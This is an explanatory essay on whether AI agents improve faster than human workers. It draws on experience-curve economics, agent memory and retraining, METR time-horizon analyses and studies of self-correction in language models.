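# Do AI agents improve faster than human workers? Learning by doing, self-correction and continuous operation

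## The claim, and three ways an agent can improve

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. An agent given a programming task opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and continues until it finishes or gives up. Companies use agents for software development, customer service and IT support. Some forecasters expect agents to improve at this work faster than people do, for three reasons: agents learn from practice, correct their own errors and run without breaks.

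In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay reported on by The Decoder, David Silver and Richard Sutton, who study learning by trial and error, argue that progress from human data alone is slowing. They consider an agent's own experience a better source because it improves as the agent does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) adds in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that copies of one model could pool what they have learned, which human employees cannot do. A single system would then in effect be learning every job at once. Patel means this as a forecast about future models, and in the same essay he complains that present ones do not get better over time as an employee does.

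Self-correction matters because the chance of failure grows with the length of a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Mollick observes in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* that the largest "thinking" models also correct themselves, so a single error no longer stops them.

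*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes several methods by which AI systems improve AI systems. It says that AI researchers are weaker than human researchers but make up for this by working without breaks and so doing more work.

Correcting an error improves only the piece of work at hand. Practice improves later work only if the agent retains something from it. Longer hours multiply whatever the agent learns per hour, so they don't help it improve if it learns nothing. The claim therefore depends on what an agent retains and where it is stored.

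### Where an agent can keep what it learns

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to text. Once a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change them. While it works, the model draws on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. Some windows hold one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Transformer puts two million at about 25 novels. The model works within a harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and selects what goes into the window.

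*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair, (θ_t, Σ_t). θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness, which the paper calls the scaffold and divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A separate symbol, X_t, represents the temporary state of the current task. An agent can improve because X changes within a task, Σ changes between tasks, or θ changes between versions of the model. The paper uses the term self-improvement only for lasting changes to Σ and θ, since X normally disappears when the task ends.

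An agent can improve within a task by correcting its own mistakes. Suppose an agent that maintains a small company's billing software receives a failing test, in which an invoice due on the last day of February falls due in March. The agent reads the error, edits the date function and runs the test again. The test still fails because the edit ignored leap years. The agent reads the new error message and revises its edit, and the test passes without human help. Only the text in the agent's context window has changed, and it now includes the failed edit and the error it caused.

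If the agent gets a similar bug the next morning in a fresh session, it starts from the same place as before. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients function normally from moment to moment but form no new memories. Patel had the same problem when he used a model to co-write essays. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them, its next suggestions were good. That improvement was lost by the end of the session.

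The billing agent can avoid this if, before its session ends, it writes a file recording that the date logic sits in one module, that the tests need a copy of the database and that leap years have caused trouble. The harness puts the file into the context window of every later session, and the next repair goes faster. The agent improves between tasks while its weights stay fixed. It may save a note, a record of past sessions or a working program.

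People disagree about how much saved material can improve an agent. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of agents in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), "You can’t just tell them something and they’ll remember it." He was describing a lack of continual learning, which means retaining what was learned from earlier tasks and using it to do later ones better. Taken literally, the remark is too strong for an agent whose harness stores notes. Patel's objection is harder to answer. He imagines a saxophone school where each student makes one attempt, writes down what went wrong and leaves, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he still holds that no sequence of notes would let the last student play well on the first try.

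The comparison fits some kinds of work better than others. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote its own chess-playing program, kept it and amended it after particular mistakes, so every later game began with an improved program rather than with advice alone. Patel concedes that written summaries suit programming better than other trades because programming is mostly text, though he has seen a coding agent undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary no longer included the reason for it. Others doubt that the missing ability matters much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method for it.

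Some months later the company switches its agent to a new model. The developer trained this model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training shifts its weights towards the attempts that scored well. Each complete attempt, from the first step to the score, is called a rollout. A verifier scores the attempts. For code it is usually a set of tests, and for other tasks it may be a person or another model. The training environment is the simulated or real setting where the model makes its attempts. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes a typical environment for code, in which a thousand agents work in parallel, each trying to add a missing feature to its own identical copy of a software project. After enough of this training, the new model fixes the leap-year bug on the first try, with or without the note.

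But it did not learn to do so at the billing company. The rollouts came from the developer's environments, and the old agent's evening of work contributed nothing unless the developer collected it for training. Patel complains that laboratories throw away most such experience. One exception he names is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It handles over 400 million requests a day, but they all train the same narrow skill for all users. Training a network on new material also tends to overwrite what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, so developers are cautious and change the weights in large batches before release. According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the harness are quick, easy to undo and tied to their context, while changes to the weights are slow and expensive and alter the model's behaviour everywhere.

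An employee has no such partition, so a programmer who fixed the leap-year bug would be slightly better at the job the next day, even without writing anything down.

### Level, rate and hours worked

Much of the evidence people cite on this question is about how well agents perform, not how fast they improve. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* describes a comparison in which agents finished tasks 88% faster than people and cost 90–96% less, but people succeeded significantly more often. These results don't show whether either side would have done better after another month of practice.

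Singh and colleagues measured the two separately. They froze each model's weights and gave it twenty rounds to play chess against a weakened version of the program Stockfish, study the games and revise its saved tools and notes. They measured progress only on separate games, whose records the agent never saw when revising. The score was the average over those games, with 100 for a win and 50 for a draw. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5 to 73.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near zero to 36.9. Sol improved by about as much as Fable but finished about where Fable had begun.

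To compare rates, Singh and colleagues divide the gain by what it cost to achieve. They call the result plasticity, and in its simplest form it is

P = (S_T − S_0) / C_T

where S_0 and S_T are the scores at the start and after T rounds, and C_T is the money spent on learning up to then, failed revisions included. Their main measure stops counting at the point where a fitted curve has made 90% of its rise, so that an agent does not look slower merely because it went on playing after it had stopped improving. Over chess, Go and the board game Hex together, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Fable 57, although Fable reached the highest score of all. The exact values deserve little weight. The starting scores in chess rest on twelve games each, so that a single game moves one by more than eight points, and the costs follow the prices that the providers happen to charge. In the dungeon game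 NetHack, moreover, Sol's score fell over the course of the experiment. A rate of improvement describes an agent at a particular kind of task, and it does not travel with the model's name.

Most tests of agents cannot show how fast an agent improves. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) attributes this to their design, in which tasks are separate and scored separately. Letting files and records persist from one task to the next makes the work continuous, but a gain counts as learning only if the test also has a series of attempts in which earlier experience could help, and controlled feedback along the way.

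The same distinction applies to hours. Suppose the billing agent repairs forty bugs between midnight and 8 a.m., in forty separate sessions, and saves nothing. The company has forty more repairs, but the agent is no better at repairing bugs than it was at midnight, and running it every night for a year wouldn't change that. An employee who repaired four bugs and remembers the one that took all afternoon has learned more, despite doing a tenth of the work.

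### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose the company hires a programmer on the day it installs the agent, and asks after six months which of them has improved more. The agent has a large advantage regardless of talent, because it can run for more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, and copies of it can run side by side. If the company instead compares how much each learns per hour worked, that advantage disappears.

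Counting attempts can reverse the result. Patel roughly estimates that a model learns about a millionth as much from each training example as a person does. He also gives the optimists' reply that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so only the speed of learning within a session matters to the customer. It can also be unclear what counts as an attempt. If EfficientZero, a game-playing system, and a person each had two hours with an Atari game that was new to them, the system would probably win. But it simulates dozens of steps for every step it plays in the real game, so it needs less experience than the person if only real play counts, and far more if simulated play is included.

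Employees and agents can be compared by cost, provided that all the costs are counted. For an employee, these include wages during the months before the work pays for itself (employers often put this at six months or more, according to Patel) and the time of colleagues who explain things. For an agent, they include computing and the people who write the tests, check the output and build the training environments. Leaving those people out makes it look as if the agent improved without human help.

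People comparing agents with workers most easily overlook who is being compared with whom. Over two years, a company may run several models in turn under one product name. Each new model's gains over the last come from the developer's training and its human researchers. Similarly, a hospital that replaces its surgeons with better-trained ones will get better results even if no surgeon has learned anything. A manager deciding whom to employ in two years' time may well need to consider the whole succession of models. But testing the claim that agents learn faster than people from doing the work requires comparing one agent, with its notes and fixed weights, with one employee.

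### The kinds of evidence

We can use theory to work out what would follow if agents learned from repetition along the same curves as factories and trainees, but not to establish that they do. Controlled experiments are better for identifying causes, because an experimenter can give one agent its saved notes and withhold them from another, but they mostly use short tasks or games with an unambiguous score. Products that developers retrain on users' reactions provide evidence from real customers at enormous scale, but the developers usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to identify what caused an improvement. Reports of single long runs show that a result is possible but not how often such runs fail, since companies have little reason to publish failures.

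Capability trends record how successive models perform, so they are only indirect evidence of how any one agent learns. Forecasts add judgement, so it matters which assumptions their conclusions depend on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, for example, grants that present methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. It concludes that this will slow rapid progress but not stop it. That conclusion relies on AI systems first inventing a method that learns from as few attempts as a person needs.

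## Theory: what learning curves predict for a worker that never stops

An experience curve relates cost or performance to accumulated practice. The best-known example comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 T. P. Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, compared the cost of aeroplanes with the number built and found that labour, material and overheads per plane fell as the total grew. Economists usually write the relation as

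C(n) = C(1) n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever n was before. If b is 0.32, that factor is 0.8, so cost falls by 20%. According to Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt this "20 percent learning curve" widely. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. The percentage stays the same, but it takes more and more planes to earn it. The first 20% needs one extra plane, and going from the thousandth plane to the two-thousandth needs a thousand.

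According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's own hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, whereas the formula above gives the cost of a single plane. The difference matters little after the first few planes, because the average falls at the same rate as the single-plane cost and stays about 50% above it.

Kenneth Arrow brought learning by doing into the theory of economic growth in 1962. Robert Solow and others had treated technical progress as something that happened as time passed. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and proposed experience as the cause. He cited Wright's curve with an exponent of one third, which means that labour per aircraft falls by about 21% each time cumulative output doubles. *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics* recounts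 that he also concluded from psychology that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Wright's formula leaves this out. In his own model, Arrow therefore measured experience by investment, reasoning that each new machine changes the conditions of work and raises new problems.

On Arrow's view, an agent that repairs the same leap-year bug forty times in a night gains much less than forty repairs' worth of experience, although the learning-curve formula counts all forty.

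### How much of the curve is learning

Costs can fall along a smooth curve without anyone having learned from repetition. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and only one of the three explanations he proposed is unambiguously learning. Jovanovic (1995) argues that much apparent learning by doing results from costly investment. When a company starts making a new product, it trains the workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets the equipment running, and these efforts keep raising productivity long afterwards. Research and development also lowers costs, but simple experience curves omit it, according to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020).

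The same could easily happen with an agent. In the months after a company installs one, its engineers write better instructions, connect more tools and fix the tests. A chart of cost per repair against the number of repairs would slope downwards even if the agent itself retained nothing from one repair to the next.

Cumulative output may also rise because costs fell, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) addresses this problem by using data from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they were at war, not because weapons had become cheap. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* reports that growth in experience and a separate trend over time contributed roughly equally to the wartime fall in the cost of military products. So practice does lower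 costs, but attributing the whole slope of a learning curve to it may make its effect look about twice as large as it is.

### What people and factories retain

How much practice helps depends heavily on the work. The gains Jovanovic surveys range from a few percentage points in some solo activities to tenfold in airframe assembly, where large groups work together.

A factory can keep much of what it learns outside its workers' heads. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant to track learning across hundreds of production processes. Defects fell as the plant built more cars. When the plant added another shift, the new workers inherited much of the improvement without repeating the first shift's early mistakes. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were an important channel for learning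 but did not retain most of the knowledge. This fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which stayed in place whoever was on duty. The new shift was in much the same position as a new session of the billing agent that opens the notes an earlier session saved.

Companies can lose experience too. Benkard, an economist, obtained the labour records of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed produced between 1970 and 1984. For the first 112 planes they follow a classic curve. Plane 112, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours went up again, which the simple formula doesn't allow. Benkard considered a strike in 1977, the hoarding of idle labour and the effects of changing the production rate, and none of them accounted for the rise. What fitted was a model in which experience decays:

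E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is the company's stock of experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of planes it finished in the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives each month. Adding δ to the simple model reduced the squared error from 12.9 to 2.9. In the fuller model, which also allows for differences between versions of the plane, Benkard estimates δ at 0.96, so 61% of the company's existing experience remains a year later.

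He doesn't suggest that individual mechanics forgot their trade that quickly. Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and the company laid off workers it often could not rehire. Its contract with the machinists' union also let senior employees move into other jobs when the workforce grew or shrank, so a single vacancy could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

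When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane, only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped with those for the older versions, even though the same plants built both on the same line. Benkard thought this was surprisingly low and took it as an upper limit on how much would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

At a constant rate of production, decay eventually stops costs from falling. A company that builds planes and keeps 96% of its experience each month can never accumulate more than 25 months' worth, because at that level it loses as much each month as it gains. An agent whose notes never decayed would go on improving. After ten years at the same rate of work, it would have nearly five times the company's stock of experience, which on a 20% curve means costs about 40% lower. Perfect retention over a decade would therefore reduce costs roughly as much as working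 round the clock. But an agent's notes can go out of date when the software changes, and a summary can lose the reason for a decision, as Patel found. A switch to a new model may resemble Lockheed's switch to a new version of its plane, with some of the saved material no longer suited to the new model.

### The extra hours and the extra copies

Suppose the billing company's programmer and its agent start at the same cost per repair, follow the same 20% curve, and lose nothing they learn. Count experience in hours of work. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so an agent that never stops gets 4.4 times as much practice. At the end of the year its unit cost, as a share of the programmer's, is

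4.38^(−0.32) = 0.62

or about 62%. Fourfold practice is a little over two doublings, and each doubling takes off a fifth. The agent would also have matched the programmer's year-end performance after 2,000 hours, which it reaches in late March.

If a thousand copies of the agent work all year and pool everything they learn, they have 4,380 times the programmer's experience, or about twelve doublings, and unit cost falls to about 7% of the programmer's. Most of this advantage comes from the number of copies, and a small part comes from running time.

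These figures assume that an agent learns as much from an hour as a person does. If it learns only a thousandth as much, a thousand copies would have to pool their experience to get back to 62%. A single agent would end the year with the equivalent of under nine human hours, and its unit cost would be nearly six times the programmer's. If models learn about a millionth as much per example, which is Patel's rough guess, around 228,000 copies would have to pool their experience to match the programmer. His guess is about how models learn in training, which may differ a good deal from how an agent learns from its notes. Experiments on training also give better evidence than his guess of how many attempts a model needs.

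The wartime evidence suggests repeating the calculation with a flatter curve. The last column below halves b to 0.16, a fall of about 11% per doubling. This is a rough allowance for factors other than practice that lower costs.

| Agents at work for a year | Experience, relative to one employee | Unit cost if b = 0.32 | Unit cost if b = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, learning as much per hour as a person | 4.4 times | 62% | 79% |
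| 1,000 pooled copies, learning as much per hour | 4,380 times | 7% | 26% |
| 1,000 pooled copies, learning a thousandth as much per hour | 4.4 times | 62% | 79% |
| One agent, learning a thousandth as much per hour | 0.004 times | 574% | 240% |

The agent also needs enough work to fill its longer hours, because experience comes from work done. If a company's software produces ten bugs a day and the programmer could already handle all ten, running the agent overnight gives it no additional practice. It would have to take on work from elsewhere or practise on invented problems, and somebody would have to make sure those resemble the real ones.

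Comparing a thousand pooled copies with one programmer also overstates the copies' advantage. Employees share what they learn through manuals, training, conversation and improvements to their equipment, and the car plant's new shift benefited from this on arrival. If a thousand employees pooled their experience as completely as the copies did, the agents' only advantage would again be their extra hours, and their unit cost would be 62% of the employees'. No workforce shares that completely, so the agents' unit cost would be somewhere between 7% and 62% of the employees', depending on how much more fully the copies' experience is pooled than the employees'.

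### Why constant practice slows down

If a worker puts in the same number of hours every year, n is proportional to t, the number of years since the work began. Unit cost then falls at a rate of about b/t a year, however many hours the worker puts in. An agent that works 8,760 hours a year and an employee who works 2,000 both cut their unit costs by 20% in the second year, because both double their experience. Both manage 12% in the third year, 9% in the fourth and a little over 3% in the tenth. The agent's unit cost stays at 62% of the employee's because the agent moved along the curve more quickly early on.

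Running more copies doesn't change this if the number of copies stays constant. A company that runs a thousand agents every year will see the same slowing gains, from a lower starting cost. Adding the same number of copies each year only doubles the rate of improvement, to about 2b/t, which still declines over time.

Cost falls by a steady percentage each year only if cumulative experience grows exponentially. If cumulative experience n grows at a rate g, then n is proportional to e^(gt), and cost is proportional to e^(−bgt). On a 20% curve, doubling total experience every year cuts cost by 20% a year. Halving cost every year requires total experience to grow 8.6-fold every year, or about 47,000-fold over five years. Running around the clock can provide a factor of 4.4, but only once. Further growth has to come from more copies, faster copies or better learning from each attempt, and the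 first two require more computing.

According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Devendra Sahal first pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law follows when production grows exponentially and costs fall exponentially. Under Moore's law, in the general form these studies use, a technology improves by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. When production grows smoothly, the two laws give nearly the same forecasts. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared both laws and four other proposed laws using cost and production data for 62 technologies. For various past dates, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and checked the errors. Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law not far behind.

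That is a respectable forecasting record for the experience curve, but it is weaker evidence that practice causes the improvement. The two laws can be clearly separated only when production is uneven, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* explains that cumulative production in the historical data mostly follows a smooth exponential. Similarly, the steady improvement in AI models doesn't show how much practice contributed, because computing, research staff and use have all grown together.

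If Wright's law describes the cause of improvement, running an agent for more hours makes it better sooner. If improvement comes with time, because researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods, a company could switch its agent off every night and have an equally good one next year.

### From falling costs to new abilities

Wright measured the cost of making aeroplanes that a factory already knew how to build, whereas people who expect agents to overtake workers are usually thinking about which tasks an agent can do at all. His formula starts from C(1), the cost of the first completed unit. C(1) is undefined for a task that the agent cannot complete, so the formula can't predict how many attempts the agent will need before its first success.

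It is possible to write the same law for performance. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) it takes the form

performance = B n^w

where performance may be low cost, speed of production or some measure of quality, and B and w are positive constants. Both constants depend on the technology and on what one chooses to measure. An exponent estimated from the cost of aeroplanes therefore provides no estimate of w for an agent's skill at programming. The billing agent might learn to fix date errors in half the time while remaining unable to redesign the database that causes them.

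A smooth curve in one measure can also produce a sudden rise in another. In the earlier example of a 100-step task in which any error ruins the result, suppose the error rate per step begins at 1% and falls by a fifth with every doubling of experience. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much practice, the error rate is 0.11%, and the agent's chance of completing the task has risen from 37% to 90%. For a task of 1,000 steps, the chance rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 34%. Someone who watched only the longer task would conclude that the agent had acquired a new ability, although its error rate had fallen by the same proportion with each doubling.

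A performance law with a positive w must eventually fail for any measure with a ceiling, such as a success rate, which can't exceed 100%, or a chess score in which every win counts 100. An agent may also stop improving well below the ceiling, as Patel's saxophone students do, because its notes can't hold the skill it lacks. No curve of this form can describe Singh and colleagues' NetHack result, in which an agent's score declined with experience, because a positive w implies improvement.

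If an agent's skill followed an experience curve, we could use the curve to estimate how much the agent would gain from more practice. We need experiments on that skill to find out whether it follows such a curve.

### Copies that merge what they learn

Patel's argument about merged copies covers the whole economy, whereas the pooling calculation concerned a thousand agents doing one job. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he supposes that developers have solved continual learning and that companies have put copies of one model to work in many jobs. He thinks a system that pooled everything those copies learn might become superintelligent quite rapidly, without any further progress in algorithms. People improve mostly through experience in a particular field, and no one lives long enough to gain it in every field.

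Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how the merging might work, crediting the idea to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model. The developer would then distil this learning into the central model in batches, training it to reproduce what the specialists can do. AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, describes a cruder version in which a developer trains its model further every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real work.

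The interval between merges matters because copies learn separately until they merge. If a thousand copies merge once a year, each has only its own 8,760 hours of experience to learn from before the merge. The copies also start out equally ignorant, so in the first week a thousand billing agents may each discover that leap years cause trouble. One agent doing the same number of tasks in sequence would have learned this only once.

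Patel expects diminishing returns for a similar reason. He writes that the first thousand agents deployed as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he wouldn't be surprised if the benefit followed a power law in the number of copies. Wright's formula is a power law. On a 20% curve, a thousand pooled copies have a unit cost 89% below a single copy's. A second thousand lowers it by another 20%, and the next 20% reduction takes two thousand more. This assumes that every copy's hour adds something new. If the copies keep meeting the same problems, as Patel suspects and as Arrow's view of learning would imply, the gains shrink faster than the formula predicts.

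Some of what is learned in one job may not carry over to another. Patel stresses that much of a job consists of skills specific to one company. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But laboratories prepare their slides differently, so a model trained for one laboratory may need to be retrained for the next, while a person picks up the difference on the job.

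Benkard's method for two versions of an airliner can be used to estimate how much this matters. If each of a thousand copies keeps all of its own experience and 70% of everyone else's, about the fraction Benkard found for two versions of the same plane, unit cost after a year is still under 8% of a single employee's, hardly worse than with complete sharing. With only 1% sharing, unit cost is about 29% of the employee's. With enough copies, even slight overlap between jobs would be valuable, provided that each copy learns as much from an hour as a person does. So the macrophage example alone doesn't defeat Patel's long-run argument. Low sample efficiency does more damage to it, because each copy then learns less from its own work as well as from the others'.

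In a reply to the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questions how fast the merged system would improve. He agrees that an AI that learns on the job might become superintelligent without better algorithms, but writes that this might happen more slowly if learning efficiently from each attempt takes a lot of computing. He estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, while developers would soon be using about 10^27 to train a single model. If a machine could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same amount of computing as a brain, existing computers could produce vastly superhuman systems almost at once. He infers that models must either learn less from each attempt than people do, or need more computing than a brain to learn as much.

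## Experiments on correcting errors within a task

Greenblatt's comparison concerns how much a model learns from each attempt, whereas self-correction takes place within one. Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability e and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. If a single unrepaired error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If it repairs nine in ten of its errors, that chance rises to 90%, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

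However, the agent has to review mostly correct work to find its errors, and it may change some of the correct steps too. If it also spoils 1% of them, 1.09% of its steps end up wrong, slightly more than without review, and its success rate on the 100-step task falls to 33%. At a 1% error rate there are 99 correct steps for every wrong one, so review helps only if the agent is more than 99 times as likely to repair a wrong step as to spoil a correct one. An agent that is wrong half the time only has to be more likely to repair a wrong step than to spoil a correct one. The more reliable an agent is, the better it has to be at telling good work from bad. A test makes this much easier, because the agent can leave alone whatever passes.

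### A constant rate of failure

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates how long its test tasks take skilled people and records how often agents complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, which is called a constant hazard. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

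S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon and works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

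Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The second inference is shaky, because the repair formula also gives a constant hazard for any value of r. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has the same success curve as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. Steady repair lengthens the half-life without changing the shape of the curve, so longer time horizons could come from better recovery or from fewer errors. The shape changes only if the hazard changes during the task, perhaps because the agent gets to know the code.

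People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and over 20% of the 12-hour ones, compared with about 6% at a constant hazard. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but points out that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

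In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and a k below 1 means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. k was estimated at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, this would mean that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, and that the risk falls more steeply for people.

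*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose that half the tasks of any given length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent then completes 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard fitted to the one-hour result predicts 12% for four hours. Success falls more slowly than predicted because nearly all the four-hour successes come from easy tasks, even though the agent never becomes more reliable during any task. Ord warned of this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

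Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. If the risk is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two separate one-hour runs as in one two-hour run. If the risk falls, the agent is more likely to succeed in the single long run, because the second hour of that run is safer than the first hour of a new one. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. In METR's older data, the results for the five strongest models suggested that the risk rises. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising risk when the analysis included all tasks, but none did when it included only those on which METR had actually timed people.

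The test relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, for example that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones. A rising risk could also just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To check this, an experimenter would have to stop the same task at several points, but METR's data contain each task at only one length.

### Correction without outside feedback

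Experiments can measure error correction directly by asking a model to check its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer and answer again without outside help. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

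Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the experimenters' use of the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model reached the correct answer. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on the everyday-knowledge questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in two rounds. But each question has five options, and random guessing among those not yet tried would have raised the score to about 88% in the same number of rounds. Most of the gain came from the key, which prevented the model from changing correct answers and gave it more guesses at the rest.

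A fair test also has to give each method the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem, and the copies got 83.0% right. A majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2% right, so the extra responses were more useful as fresh attempts than as discussion.

A year later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers can train models to correct their own mistakes. The researchers started with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of hard maths problems at the first attempt and 41.4% after trying to correct itself. It corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%. Training the model on examples of good corrections helped little.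 In one version, the model learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged, and its accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts. The examples also contained the original model's mistakes, which differed from those the model made after training.

Kumar and colleagues therefore had the model practise correcting its own mistakes, in two stages. They first rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to what the original model would have written, so that the model could not just improve its first answers. They then rewarded both answers, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. After this training, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first. The model now changed correct answers to wrong ones on only 1.4% of the problems, which implies that it corrected wrong answers on 5.8%, barely more than before. Nearly all of the improvement came from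 leaving correct answers alone. Training required an answer checker, but the finished model corrected itself without one.

The general claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper therefore no longer holds, and their accuracy figures describe models that developers replaced long ago. Their explanation has held up better. Self-correction was limited in 2023 because models could not judge which of their answers were right, and Kumar and colleagues' training improved that ability.

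### Errors that stay in the context window

A record of a mistake, such as the billing agent's failed leap-year edit, can help an agent avoid repeating it. But language models also learn in training to continue a text the way it began, so a text full of mistakes may lead them to make more.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

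To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. When the history had no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, presumably because the text was so long, though models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell further, and using a larger model did not prevent this. The more mistakes a model saw in its own past answers, the more it made afterwards, which is the opposite of learning by doing.

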